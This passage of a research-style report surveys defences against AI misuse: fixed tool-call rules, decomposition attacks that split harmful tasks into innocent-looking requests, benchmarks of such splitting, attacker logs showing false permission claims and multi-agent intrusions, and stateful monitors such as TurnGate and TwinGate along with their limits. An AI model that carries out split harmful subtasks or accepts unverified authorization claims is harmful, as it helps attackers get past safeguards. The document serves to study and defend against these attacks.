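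Another system, Progent, checks the name and arguments of every tool call against fixed rules. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026), its developers reported that it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The share of tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3% in ordinary use, and rose from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack. Blocking an injected action probably left the agent free to continue with the user's task.

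These systems can guarantee that an agent never breaks a rule, but the rules may not cover every harmful action. Singh and Srinivasa studied one such gap, using a coding agent that sometimes had to upload a status report. They measured harm by checking which files changed and what data a test server received.

A sandbox without network access prevented all the harm the researchers measured, but only 6 of 8 harmless runs succeeded in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another. The researchers then let a program outside the sandbox send requests to approved services. The uploads worked again, but the program also delivered secrets when an injected instruction told the agent to include them, because the rule checked only the destination of a request and not its contents.

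Searching the contents of uploads for secrets helped only partly. A filter that looked for complete lines from protected files allowed all the harmless uploads, but it missed secrets that the agent encoded or sent only in part. In a separate test, the researchers' own measuring software missed three leaks. The computational gap therefore reappears here, because a checker has to decode a message's contents even when it can easily see the destination.

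The alternative is to specify what the agent may send. Singh and Srinivasa tried allowing only a status report with exactly the expected text. This blocked both of their attacks, but it also rejected harmless reports with slightly different formatting. A version that ignored formatting differences accepted those reports and still blocked the attacks. The tests were tiny, with 12 and 4 runs on one model. A list of permitted messages is much more practical for a routine upload than for a general assistant's answers, because a status report has only a few correct forms.

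Prevention and detection also protect against different attackers. FIDES assumes that the user is trustworthy and that the attacker controls only outside data. In the phishing trace, the user was the attacker, and every request had the user's full authority. A permission limit could still have stopped the agent from creating an email account or logging in to an outside company's system. If the user needs those abilities for honest work, the developer has to rely on a monitor to check how the agent uses them.

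A developer has good reason to use both fixed rules and a monitor. The rules can stop actions that the agent should never take, however the instruction arrived, and the monitor can look for harmful uses of the actions the rules allow.

### When the answer does the harm

A check on actions can't help when the harm lies in information the agent gives the user. In the Gemini example, the forbidden material was the answer itself, so there was no later email or payment for a developer to stop. Anything the user did with the material would have happened outside Google's systems.

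The Oxford benchmark provides little evidence about such cases because it judges harm by what an agent does. Under its rules for labelling E, drafting a harmful document doesn't count if the agent never sends it. The model that assigned the labels found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful split-task traces, and the researchers left those traces out of the timing scores. Waiting until the agent sends a phishing email makes sense, because the draft alone harms nobody. But instructions for making a weapon are dangerous as soon as the wrong person can read them, so a developer has to stop them before they reach the user, by checking the request, the model's internal processing or the answer.

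## Harmful tasks split into harmless requests

The checks described so far look for harm in one exchange or in one agent's job, but in a decomposition attack, no single exchange has to be harmful.

Suppose the rules of a treasure hunt forbid contestants from asking where the prize is. A contestant who has worked out how the clues fit together asks one librarian which church in town has the tallest tower, another which street leads to that church, and a third which shop on that street opened in 1902. The prize is in that shop. Each librarian answers an ordinary question, and none knows that anyone is looking for a prize.

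### What counts as a decomposition attack

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, express the attack as a formula. If the guarded model's answers to the separate requests are y₁, …, yₙ, the attacker's result is:

Y = C(y₁, …, yₙ)

C is whatever combines the answers, which may be the attacker or another model. In the strict sense, Y completes the harmful task, C could not have completed it without the answers, and no single request or answer breaks the developer's rules.

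The question about the shop is already in plain language, so there is nothing to decode, as there would be with a question in Base64. A checker could be as capable as the guarded model, read its activations and chain of thought, and still find only a question about a shop. The guarded model has no hidden meaning to work out either, so there is no computational gap between the two to close.

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish decomposition from reconstruction. In reconstruction, a user splits up a forbidden word for the model to join, but the model still has to write a forbidden answer, and an output filter can catch it. They compare decomposition to a known problem with anonymous data. Deleting names from a database doesn't protect a person whose age, postcode and job form a unique combination, because someone can match that combination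 to another source.

### From mosaic prompts to pairs of models

Glukhov and colleagues described the attack in 2023 and called it "mosaic prompts". They note that Isaac Asimov had used much the same idea as a loophole in his fictional laws of robotics. Several robots together poisoned someone, though each took only a step that seemed innocent to it.

They argue that any text consists of smaller parts, and that a useful model must be allowed to write the smallest ones, such as letters. A filter that judges each answer in its own conversation has no access to the other answers or to the attacker's plan for joining them. They conclude that filtering cannot solve the problem and recommend ordinary security measures such as access controls and monitoring of users.

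In the most extreme case, a model is limited to two different answers, and a user can still extract a forbidden text by having the model report it one bit at a time in separate conversations. This isn't strictly decomposition, because the model has to work out the forbidden text each time, so a check on its activations or reasoning might find evidence of it.

The 2023 argument was theoretical. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt measured what an attacker gains by pairing a strong guarded model with a weak one that refuses less. One task was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary program, and Llama 2 70B added the flaw. The pair succeeded on 43% of 300 tasks, while neither model alone exceeded about 3%.

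When the researchers had each model do both halves of the job, Llama 2 70B still succeeded only 3.3% of the time, so the gain came from combining two models and not from splitting the task. The gain was smaller for Mistral 7B, a weak model that could already do much of the work, which went from 24% alone to 50% with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 judged whether the programs worked and had the flaw, so the exact rates are less certain than the large differences between them. Jones and his co-authors conclude that even a perfectly aligned model, one that never writes anything harmful, can enable harm.

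### Measuring what leaks

An attack success rate doesn't suit decomposition well, since it usually counts forbidden answers and there may be none. In 2024, Glukhov and colleagues proposed measuring how much the attacker learns. Let p be the probability that the attacker's own model gives to the correct answer before the attack, and p′ the probability afterwards. The leak is

p′ × log(p′ / p)

If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leak is about 1.98 with natural logarithms. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the ratio is the same, but the leak is only about 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

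They tested this on questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. With Mistral 7B as the attacker's model, average leakage on biology questions was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for a standard jailbreak. Decomposition also triggered the safety filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15. On chemistry questions with the same model, the difference in leakage could easily have been due to chance.

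The paper also includes a theorem about how much usefulness a service must give up to guarantee a limit on leaks. Suppose a service wants to limit the total leak over 100 requests to 1. If the leaks add up, each request may leak 0.01 on average. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.5, the service can meet the limit by giving the real answer 2% of the time and a blank otherwise. That would ruin the service for honest users with similar questions. Under a more general and less severe result in the paper, a service can remain useful for questions that have little to do with the forbidden one.

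### The Pennsylvania benchmark

Brown and colleagues found that strong models did not refuse the example tasks that Jones and his co-authors had published, and that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions. These early tests therefore had a gap, because an attacker has no reason to split a question that the model will answer directly.

They therefore built a benchmark, first released as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* and later revised, from questions that an attacker would need to split. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to be harder and more harmful, and each new question had to pass three filters:

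1. **Answerable.** Three strong models that were willing to answer all had to choose the same option.
2. **Refused.** A safety-trained Claude Sonnet model had to decline the question.
3. **Hard.** Two weaker models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x22B, had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs.

Only 50 biology questions remained, about 1% of the candidates. The paper gives the number of candidates as 4,800 in one place and 7,500 in another. A smaller set covers cybersecurity.

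The benchmark measures misuse uplift, which is the share of tasks an attacker completes with the strong model's help minus the share that the weak model completes alone:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

T is the set of tasks. In the main tests, Qwen2.5 7B split each question and combined the answers. Every attack could send the strong model at most twelve requests per question. An improved version split each question into more pieces, using a model that the researchers had trained on harmless questions. The table compares both versions with four established jailbreaks.

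| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split | Split, improved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% correct | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |

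Splitting had by far its largest advantage on GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks best. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often answered the original questions, splitting did worse than a jailbreak. This suggests that attackers will turn to splitting as jailbreaks get harder.

The rise from 1.3% to about half overstates the attacker's gain. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing gets 25% right. GPT-5 scored below that only because refusals counted as wrong answers. Splitting gained the attacker about 20 to 26 percentage points over guessing. The gain from using GPT-5 is smaller still, because Qwen2.5 7B scored between about 28% and 33% when it did every step of the attack itself.

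The result is also uncertain because the benchmark is small. For a random sample of 50 questions and a success rate of 45%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points in either direction. The answer key is the option that three models agreed on, so a mistake they shared would go unnoticed. Choosing the right option is much easier than carrying out a long procedure, where one wrong step can ruin the whole attempt.

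Splitting lowered the score on ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong model was willing to answer. Splitting is therefore useful only as a way around refusals. The gain also shrank when the attacker had a better model. Qwen3 235B, a large open model, answered 73% of the questions both alone and with help from GPT-5, although help from Gemini 2.5 still added 12 points. As open models improve, attackers will have less need of a guarded model, and a developer who stops task splitting will prevent less harm.

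### How harmless the pieces look

Brown and colleagues mapped the activations of one hidden layer of Llama 3 8B in two dimensions for several kinds of prompt. Jailbreaks lay near the refused questions, while split requests mostly lay near WMDP questions that models answer. The more pieces a question was split into, the more harmless they looked. Such maps distort distances, so this one only suggests that a probe would have trouble detecting split requests.

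Tests with a classifier give firmer evidence. The researchers asked how well Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, could tell whether a prompt came from a refused question or from an ordinary WMDP question:

| Classifier | AUROC on jailbreaks | AUROC on split requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on examples of the same attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 |

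The harmless prompts in this test were also about hazardous biology or computer security. A classifier could probably separate split requests from everyday traffic more easily, but it might do so by flagging the subject, which would also flag requests from students and researchers.

An AUROC of 0.76 is well above chance, so many of the pieces still carried some sign of the harmful task they came from. The strong models reacted to these signs too, with GPT-5 answering only 48% of the split requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%. Much of what the benchmark counts as decomposition therefore fails the strict definition, because a filter could reasonably have refused some of the pieces. A more careful attacker would leave fewer signs but might get less useful answers.

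### Monitoring each user

Since single requests revealed so little, Brown and colleagues also tested stateful monitors, which judge a user's requests together. The simplest monitor read only a window of the most recent requests. It worked when about half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but failed when harmless requests pushed the harmful ones out of the window.

Their preferred monitor keeps the 30 most suspicious requests from the user's whole history, as scored by the trained version of Llama Guard. A language model then reads them and decides whether the user is an attacker. With Llama 3 70B making the decision, the AUROC was 0.86, up from 0.71 when the same model judged single requests. With the smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Recognizing that several questions serve one purpose apparently takes a fairly capable model.

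At the threshold that caught 90% of attackers, only 13% to 19% of the monitor's flags were correct. The researchers emphasize that this share held steady even when just one in 4,000 of an attacker's requests was harmful, whereas almost no flags on single requests were correct at that dilution. But the simulated histories contained at most 400 requests. If that limit also applied in this test, around 90% or more of the "attackers" in the most diluted case had sent nothing harmful, and no monitor could have recognized them. The steady share may just reflect how many of the simulated users were attackers. The AUROC is better evidence that the monitor works, and it supports using the monitor to choose accounts for review, not to ban them automatically. All of this assumes the developer can link the requests to one user.

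### Splitting an agent's work

An agent can carry out each part of a split task, not just answer questions about it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents in a simulated company with databases, file storage, a chat service and a code repository. Nearly half of the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. GPT-4o split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average.

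The researchers gave each task to seven agents, first whole and then as subtasks, one at a time. They cleared the conversation after every subtask, as if each came from a different account, but kept the agent's changes to the simulated company. They counted a task as completed only if every required change had happened.

| Agent's model | Whole task refused | Whole task completed | Any subtask refused | Split task completed |
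|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 0% | 16.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 0% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 23.8% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 32.0% |

Of the five closed models, the two newest American ones, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused subtasks most often and completed the fewest split tasks. But refusals accounted for only 32% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 26% of Opus 5's. In the rest, the agent attempted the work but made mistakes, which the researchers attribute to overthinking. A later model that makes fewer mistakes could therefore complete more harmful tasks even if it refused just as many subtasks.

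Splitting a task also seems to make it easier. Qwen3-Coder refused fewer than a quarter of the tasks when given them whole, yet its success rate doubled when it received them in steps. Some of the other models' increase may also come from clearer instructions. But the tasks required a capable model, since a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified not to refuse attempted every whole task and completed none.

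Three external safety classifiers labelled about 97% of the 1,522 subtasks harmless. If each subtask has an independent 3% chance of being flagged, a classifier will flag at least one subtask in about 17% of tasks split into six (1 − 0.97⁶). That would not stop most attacks, but a developer who could link the subtasks would have a reason to look at the other subtasks in a flagged task.

Splitting a task for an agent also leaves more evidence than splitting a question. The treasure hunter joins the answers in private, while the agents in DecompBench altered records in a shared system. Someone who checks that system may find the harmful result even if every instruction looked routine. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested could use such evidence within one conversation, but a monitor in DecompBench would have to follow it across several.

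### What real attackers' logs contain

People already split dishonest work into separate requests. Brown and colleagues cite an OpenAI report about people who applied for remote jobs under false identities. These applicants asked a language model for cover letters and answers to interview questions one at a time, just as honest applicants do.

*Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 4, 2026), from Cisco's security research group Talos, provides broader evidence. The researchers studied prompt logs and other files from attackers' computers that ran tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had accidentally exposed these files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

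One of the attackers' most common methods was to claim to own the system under attack, and the model often accepted this without proof. Other attackers described their work as a security competition or as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Some wrote a general statement of permission into the files an agent reads at the start of every session. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding.

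Attackers also split risky work over several sessions and files, which Cisco Talos describes as effective. The clearest case is Hephaestus, a set of tools that divided intrusions among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles. No agent was given the full objective, and the instructions were neutrally worded. The operators broke into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, and the researchers found little or no sign that the models had objected.

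In other cases, models refused. Some asked for written authorization, and one declined to build a form for stealing passwords. These refusals didn't always help. One model objected only after it had supplied a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic, and another attacker switched to a model without safeguards after being refused.

The logs are good evidence that real attackers split tasks and that this sometimes works, but not of how often either happens. Cisco Talos gives no total number of attackers or attempts, and it chose its cases to illustrate a range of behaviour. The sample also includes only people who left their files exposed, and more careful attackers may work differently.

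For the same reasons, the logs don't show that encoding is rare or ineffective. Someone who can get help by claiming to own a server doesn't need a cipher. All the cases concern hacking, fraud and similar crimes, where models must also help legitimate security staff. Stricter classifiers screen requests about biological weapons, and attackers may have to disguise those requests.

False claims of permission are a separate problem from encoding and decomposition. As with the question about the garden shed, the request is in plain language and only the user's right to make it is in doubt. A developer has to verify that right some other way.

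## Judging requests by their history

A stateful monitor judges each request to a language model service together with earlier ones, so it might detect where they lead. In the same way, a librarian who had answered all three of the contestant's questions might have noticed that they led to the prize. Stateful monitors can work well when the service knows which requests belong together. A result from August 2026 shows that when an attacker can hide this connection, reading the requests more skilfully doesn't solve the problem.

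### What a stateful monitor stores and when it acts

The simplest stateful monitor keeps the whole conversation and has a language model reread it at every turn. This becomes less reliable as the history grows. *Paranoid Monitors* (2026) reports that in a simulated bank-transfer task, standard monitors gave harmless records higher suspicion scores than malicious ones once the records exceeded 30,000 tokens. It proposes splitting the work into two stages, one that keeps a ledger and one that judges it. Other monitors store a summary, or an embedding of each request, which is a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

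A monitor also needs a rule for adding up evidence. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, used a classic one called CUSUM (cumulative sum), which keeps a running total:

G_i = max(0, G_(i−1) + ℓ_i)

The total G starts at 0, and the monitor adds ℓ_i, the evidence from turn i, after each turn. ℓ_i is positive if the turn's score is more typical of harmful turns than of harmless ones, and negative if the reverse is true. The total can't fall below 0, so a user can't offset later harmful requests by asking many harmless questions first. The monitor stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 5 and evidence of −1, −1, 2, 2, −1 and 2, the total goes 0, 0, 2, 4, 3, 5, and the monitor stops the conversation at the sixth turn.

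CUSUM is mathematically guaranteed to detect a change about as fast as any rule with the same rate of false alarms, but only if the evidence is negative on average in harmless conversations and positive once an attack begins. Pratap and colleagues tested the rule on open models with publicly shared jailbreaks, all written in fluent, ordinary language. It caught only 12.1% of the successful jailbreaks because the individual turns gave it almost no evidence to add up.

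CUSUM combines scores given to each turn separately, so it can detect a harmful conversation only if some of its turns look suspicious on their own. A monitor has to evaluate the turns together to detect a harmful request spread across turns that each look innocent.

### Requests in one conversation

In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor. At each new request, a language model reads the requests so far and judges whether they add up to a harmful goal. They tested it on DecomposedHarm, their human-checked collection of harmful agent tasks split into innocent-looking steps. Two later studies retested the monitor and got very different results.

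Pramod and colleagues built their split-task traces from the 582 harmful and 583 harmless series of requests in DecomposedHarm. With Gemma 4 and two of the 2025 prompts, the monitor caught 94% to 95% of the harmful traces and flagged at most 10% of the harmless ones. However, most of its flags came too early by the benchmark's standard.

In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the sequential monitor missed 41% of attacks and stopped 35% of harmless conversations, even with GPT-5.2, a much larger model. Two differences from Pramod and colleagues' test probably lowered its score. The harmless conversations were harder to tell apart from attacks because they used the same technical vocabulary, and the monitor received only the user's requests, without the tools' results.

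Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor needs the model's draft answer as well. The same questions may be harmless if the model replies in general terms and harmful if it supplies the missing details. They therefore look for the first turn at which the answer would complete the harm:

t* = the smallest t for which Suff(x_t, g) = 1

Here x_t is the conversation up to turn t, including the draft answer, and g is the harmful goal. Suff equals 1 if a capable person could achieve g with that information. If the contestant asks one librarian all three questions, Suff first equals 1 at turn 3, so t* is 3, because the name of the shop is the last piece of information needed. If the librarian doesn't know which shop it is, Suff never equals 1 and there is no reason to block anything.

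Their monitor, TurnGate, reads each draft answer before the user receives it and decides whether to release it. The researchers trained it on computer-generated conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, with t* labeled in the harmful ones. They then used reinforcement learning to reward blocks at exactly the right turn and penalize missed, early and mistaken blocks. The table compares TurnGate with other monitors on conversations kept out of the training data.

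| Monitor | Attacks blocked at the right turn | Attacks blocked too early | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, reading the conversation and draft answer | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the conversation and draft answer | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 82.6% |
| Sequential monitor with GPT-5.2 | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| Small model trained on whole-conversation labels | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 60.9% |
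| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 83.4% |

TurnGate's lead seems to depend more on its training labels than on its access to draft answers. GPT-5.2 had draft answers too and missed most attacks. A model of the same size as TurnGate, trained only on whether each conversation was harmful, missed fewer attacks than TurnGate, but it usually blocked them too early and stopped many more harmless conversations.

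TurnGate still stopped 16.6% of the harmless conversations. The researchers had designed these to resemble attacks, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, but they didn't measure it. Much of TurnGate's skill also depended on training in the same subject. It missed 50% of cybersecurity attacks when trained only on chemistry, compared with 21% when trained on cybersecurity.

In a live test, attackers who could react to a block succeeded 26% of the time when allowed the fewest attempts and nearly 68% of the time when allowed five times as many. Repeated attempts therefore make the monitor less effective, even when it has the whole conversation.

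### Requests from many accounts

An attacker who spreads requests over several accounts leaves no single conversation for TurnGate to read. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, a team that includes four of the researchers behind the Pennsylvania benchmark, built a monitor that looks for related requests across accounts. It works in four steps:

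1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. Software computes an embedding of the request and adds it to the nearest cluster of earlier requests, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests and drops duplicates.
4. If the new request is fairly suspicious, or the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

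The software compares each request with a limited number of clusters instead of every earlier request, and it rarely calls the language model in step 4. It therefore adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

The researchers tested the stateful monitor on cybersecurity exercises split among several agents and mixed into harmless traffic, most of it from coding agents. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and disrupted 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor without memory caught 75% while disrupting a similar share. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 66% and the one without memory caught 55%, with both disrupting about 1.5% of harmless conversations. The stateful monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew very large, and real attacks are much rarer than one in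 a hundred conversations.

Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the system. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of the same prompt even after switching accounts.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the service has no reliable information about accounts. Its system computes two embeddings of every request. One represents the request's literal meaning. The other comes from a model trained to place the parts of one harmful task close together, even if they look unrelated. For example, a request for a script that searches through folders should end up near the other parts of a plan to build ransomware.

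TwinGate first checks whether a new request means almost the same as an earlier one, and if so repeats its earlier decision. This keeps a popular harmless question from triggering an alarm every time someone asks it. Otherwise, TwinGate blocks the request if the request's second embedding is close enough to that of any earlier request. The first part of an attack always gets through because it has no earlier part to match.

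In tests on harmful goals absent from its training data, TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of the attacks. It wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests, the lowest rate among these stateful monitors. In one test, the first block came on average at request 2.65, after the attacker had received one or two answers. TwinGate reduced a live automated attacker's success rate from 99% to 9%, and an attacker with complete knowledge of the system succeeded only 18% of the time.

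TwinGate can handle 1,700 requests a second, but at that rate it would fill the memory of one graphics processor, which held the embeddings of about six million requests, in about an hour. The researchers saved space by merging similar entries. Detection held up well when the system kept entries for only a quarter of the traffic, even with the attack requests spread as far apart as possible, but it got noticeably worse at 15%.

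TwinGate cannot detect whether two matching requests come from the same person, so its low false-positive rate seems to depend on how often harmless users ask for the same pieces as attackers. The harmless requests in its tests came from general collections of instructions, which probably contain few such requests.

### Two worlds with the same record

Two of TwinGate's researchers examined this problem with new colleagues in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun et al., August 2026). The paper describes two hypothetical worlds in which a service receives the same three requests, A, B and C, from three accounts that it can't connect. Together, the answers complete a forbidden task.

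| Account | Request | Who receives the answer in one world | Who receives it in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | The attacker | A tourist |
| 2 | B | The attacker | A delivery driver |
| 3 | C | The attacker | A local historian |

In the treasure hunt, A is the question about the church, B the one about the street and C the one about the shop. The attacker has all three answers and can find the prize, but the three strangers each have only one and never meet, so they cannot find it.

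A monitor that decides from the record alone makes the same decisions in both worlds. The record is the same in both when A arrives, so the monitor makes the same decision about A. The record is therefore still the same when B arrives, and likewise when C does. The same holds for a monitor that makes random choices, because the same coin tosses lead to the same decisions. If the monitor allows all three requests, the attack succeeds in one world. If it refuses C, it stops the attack in that world but turns away the historian in the other.

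Analyzing the record further doesn't help, because the draft answers, classifier scores and activations are the same in both worlds. So are the weights of a model that keeps learning from its traffic.

The two worlds need not be equally likely, since clues such as timing and style can favour one of them. These clues stop helping once an attacker's requests look just like those of unrelated users.

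### What it costs to block without knowing

In that case, the monitor can still stop attacks by refusing everyone who asks for a particular piece. Sun and colleagues calculate the smallest possible loss from these refusals for an ideal monitor, which has unlimited computing power and can identify exactly which piece each request supplies.

Suppose harmless users ask for A 10 times, for B 20 times and for C 50 times. An attacker needs all three pieces, so the monitor only has to withhold one, and A is the cheapest choice. If it refuses every request for A, it stops the attack and turns away 10 harmless requests. If it tosses a coin once and refuses all requests for A only on heads, it stops half of all attacks and turns away five harmless requests on average. In general, the lowest attack success rate it can achieve is

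max(0, 1 − W/D)

where W is the average number of harmless requests the monitor may refuse and D is the number of harmless requests for the cheapest piece. If the developer allows it to refuse 1% of the 80 harmless requests, W is 0.8, and 92% of attacks succeed.

A monitor can do much better if harmless users recur in recognizable groups. For example, all the harmless questions about the tower might come from a walking-tour company that has asked about churches every week for a year. The monitor can then answer the company and refuse a newcomer. In the researchers' data, if the harmless requests for each piece came from a stable group and the attacker had one attempt, such a rule stopped every attack while refusing only about 0.8% of the harmless requests. When every harmless user was also new, stopping every attack required refusing 17.5% of the harmless requests.

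Repeated attempts remove most of this advantage. If a monitor lets a kind of request through 10% of the time, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9^20). With stable groups and a 1% limit on refusals, the lowest possible attack success rate rose from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

The attacker also learns from each decision, while the monitor gets no feedback on whether a refusal was right. In simulations, an attacker with a fixed approach typically succeeded 47% of the time, and one that learned from the service's decisions succeeded 99% of the time.

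Part of this effect depends on how a developer counts refusals of harmless users. If every refusal counts, a harmless user who keeps trying adds several to the total and uses up the monitor's allowance. Sun and colleagues show that if the developer instead counts only the users who never get an answer, once each, more attempts don't make the ideal trade-off worse. But the ideal monitor has to refuse the same piece every time, however the user asks for it. Real monitors have gaps, and an attacker with many attempts is likely to find one.

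### The experiment

To measure how real monitors perform, Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks with unauthorized goals that an attacker would have to split. The tasks needed 365 pieces of code in total, which a commercial model would supply when asked for each one separately. The researchers also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code and 1.5 million ordinary requests unrelated to the tasks.

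They compared ten policies: no defence, eight monitors that a developer could run in practice, and one policy with perfect knowledge of which piece each request supplied. Some of the monitors were adapted from the systems described above. A policy counted as usable if it blocked no more than 1% of the matching harmless requests and no more than 0.5% of the ordinary ones.

The table shows results for 11 families of tasks that were new to all the monitors, with the attacker allowed one attempt. The researchers set the thresholds on other tasks.

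| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matching harmless requests blocked | Ordinary requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier that judges one request at a time | 99.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Clusters across accounts, after Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests, after the sequential monitor | 2.5% | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| Language model that also receives descriptions of forbidden tasks | 48.6% | 19.0% | 0% |
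| Perfect knowledge of the pieces, all accounts pooled | 0% | 25.5% | 0% |

Every policy that stayed within both limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed. With a second attempt, every attack succeeded. The running summary stopped nearly every attack, but only by refusing about two thirds of the harmless users who wanted the same code.

Poorly chosen thresholds explain only part of this. When the researchers chose the best threshold for these tasks after the fact, 96% of attacks still succeeded at the 1% limit and 60% at a 10% limit.

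The language models that served as judges had only 2 billion parameters, because larger ones would have cost too much to run on so many requests. Better judges would probably have done better, but they couldn't have solved the problem, because even the policy with perfect knowledge didn't. When that policy pooled all accounts, it stopped every attack but also refused a quarter of the matching harmless requests. Tracking each account separately avoided those refusals, but it stopped no attacks because the attacker never used an account twice. A monitor that also knew who would combine the answers could have stopped every attack without refusing anyone else.

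The 99% figure depends heavily on how many harmless users request the same pieces. The tests that produced it had about 12 matching harmless requests for every attack request. When there was only one per attack request, two of the monitors that stayed within the limits reduced attack success to 40% and 65%. After five attempts, those rates rose to 84% and 100%. Nobody knows the real ratio, because public records of chatbot use don't show who combines answers outside the service. The tasks and the matching requests were artificial and covered only programming, so the experiment is better evidence of why monitors fail than of how often attacks would succeed on a commercial service.

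### How realistic the assumptions are

The result's main assumptions are that an attacker can get as many new, unconnected identities as needed at no cost, and that the service has no evidence beyond its own record of requests.

Real attackers are often less careful than the first assumption requires. Brown and colleagues describe an attack on about thirty targets in which the attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code and split the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic later uncovered the attack by connecting evidence from separate sessions. The testers who reused their jailbreaks across accounts made a similar mistake. Clustering is therefore still worthwhile, although it fails against attackers who leave no such traces. The attackers in the Talos logs split their work over sessions and files, but the logs don't show how many also hid the links between their accounts.

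The second assumption is more realistic for a chatbot than for an agent, which leaves altered files and records in the systems where it works. A victim may also report the damage. This evidence doesn't come from the requests, so the argument about the two worlds doesn't cover it. It may arrive too late to prevent the harm, but it can help a developer find the accounts involved.

Sun and colleagues list several ways for a service to get around the limit, including payments, rate limits, more reliable identification of users and permission for particular kinds of work. They tested none of these, so the support for each is mainly argument.

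### Costs for new accounts and identity checks

Charging for each new account would weaken the assumption that identities are free. If an attack needs five pieces, each piece takes four attempts, and every attempt comes from a new account that costs $5, the attacker would pay $100. That might put off someone who is curious or who attacks thousands of victims for small sums, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded group. The fee would also keep out many honest people, including some who have no bank card.

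A service could make users wait a month after opening an account before they can ask about sensitive subjects. An attacker would then have to prepare accounts in advance, which takes planning and gives the service more time to find links between them. The wait would cost honest users no money, but it would also delay a student with an urgent question.

Identity checks could make it much harder for one person to hold many accounts. The service could then treat that person's requests as one history, which would give monitors like TurnGate a reasonable chance of detecting an attack. An attacker could still get around the checks by borrowing or stealing other people's identities, or by working with accomplices.

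Users would lose considerable privacy. People ask chatbots about their health, debts and legal problems, and a verified account attaches a name to those questions. A stateful monitor also has to keep some record of them. The longer it keeps the record, the better it can detect an attacker who waits between requests, and the more a thief or a government could learn from it. The TwinGate paper itself describes indefinite storage as incompatible with privacy principles. Some people also lack the documents needed for verification or have good reason not to show them.

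Privacy-preserving credentials, which Sun and colleagues mention, might reduce this drawback. An independent body could check a person's documents and issue a credential that proves the holder has only one account, without revealing the holder's identity to the service. The service could still link the person's requests. However, a long series of questions can reveal who asked them, even without a name, and people without documents would still be left out.

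### Permission for sensitive work

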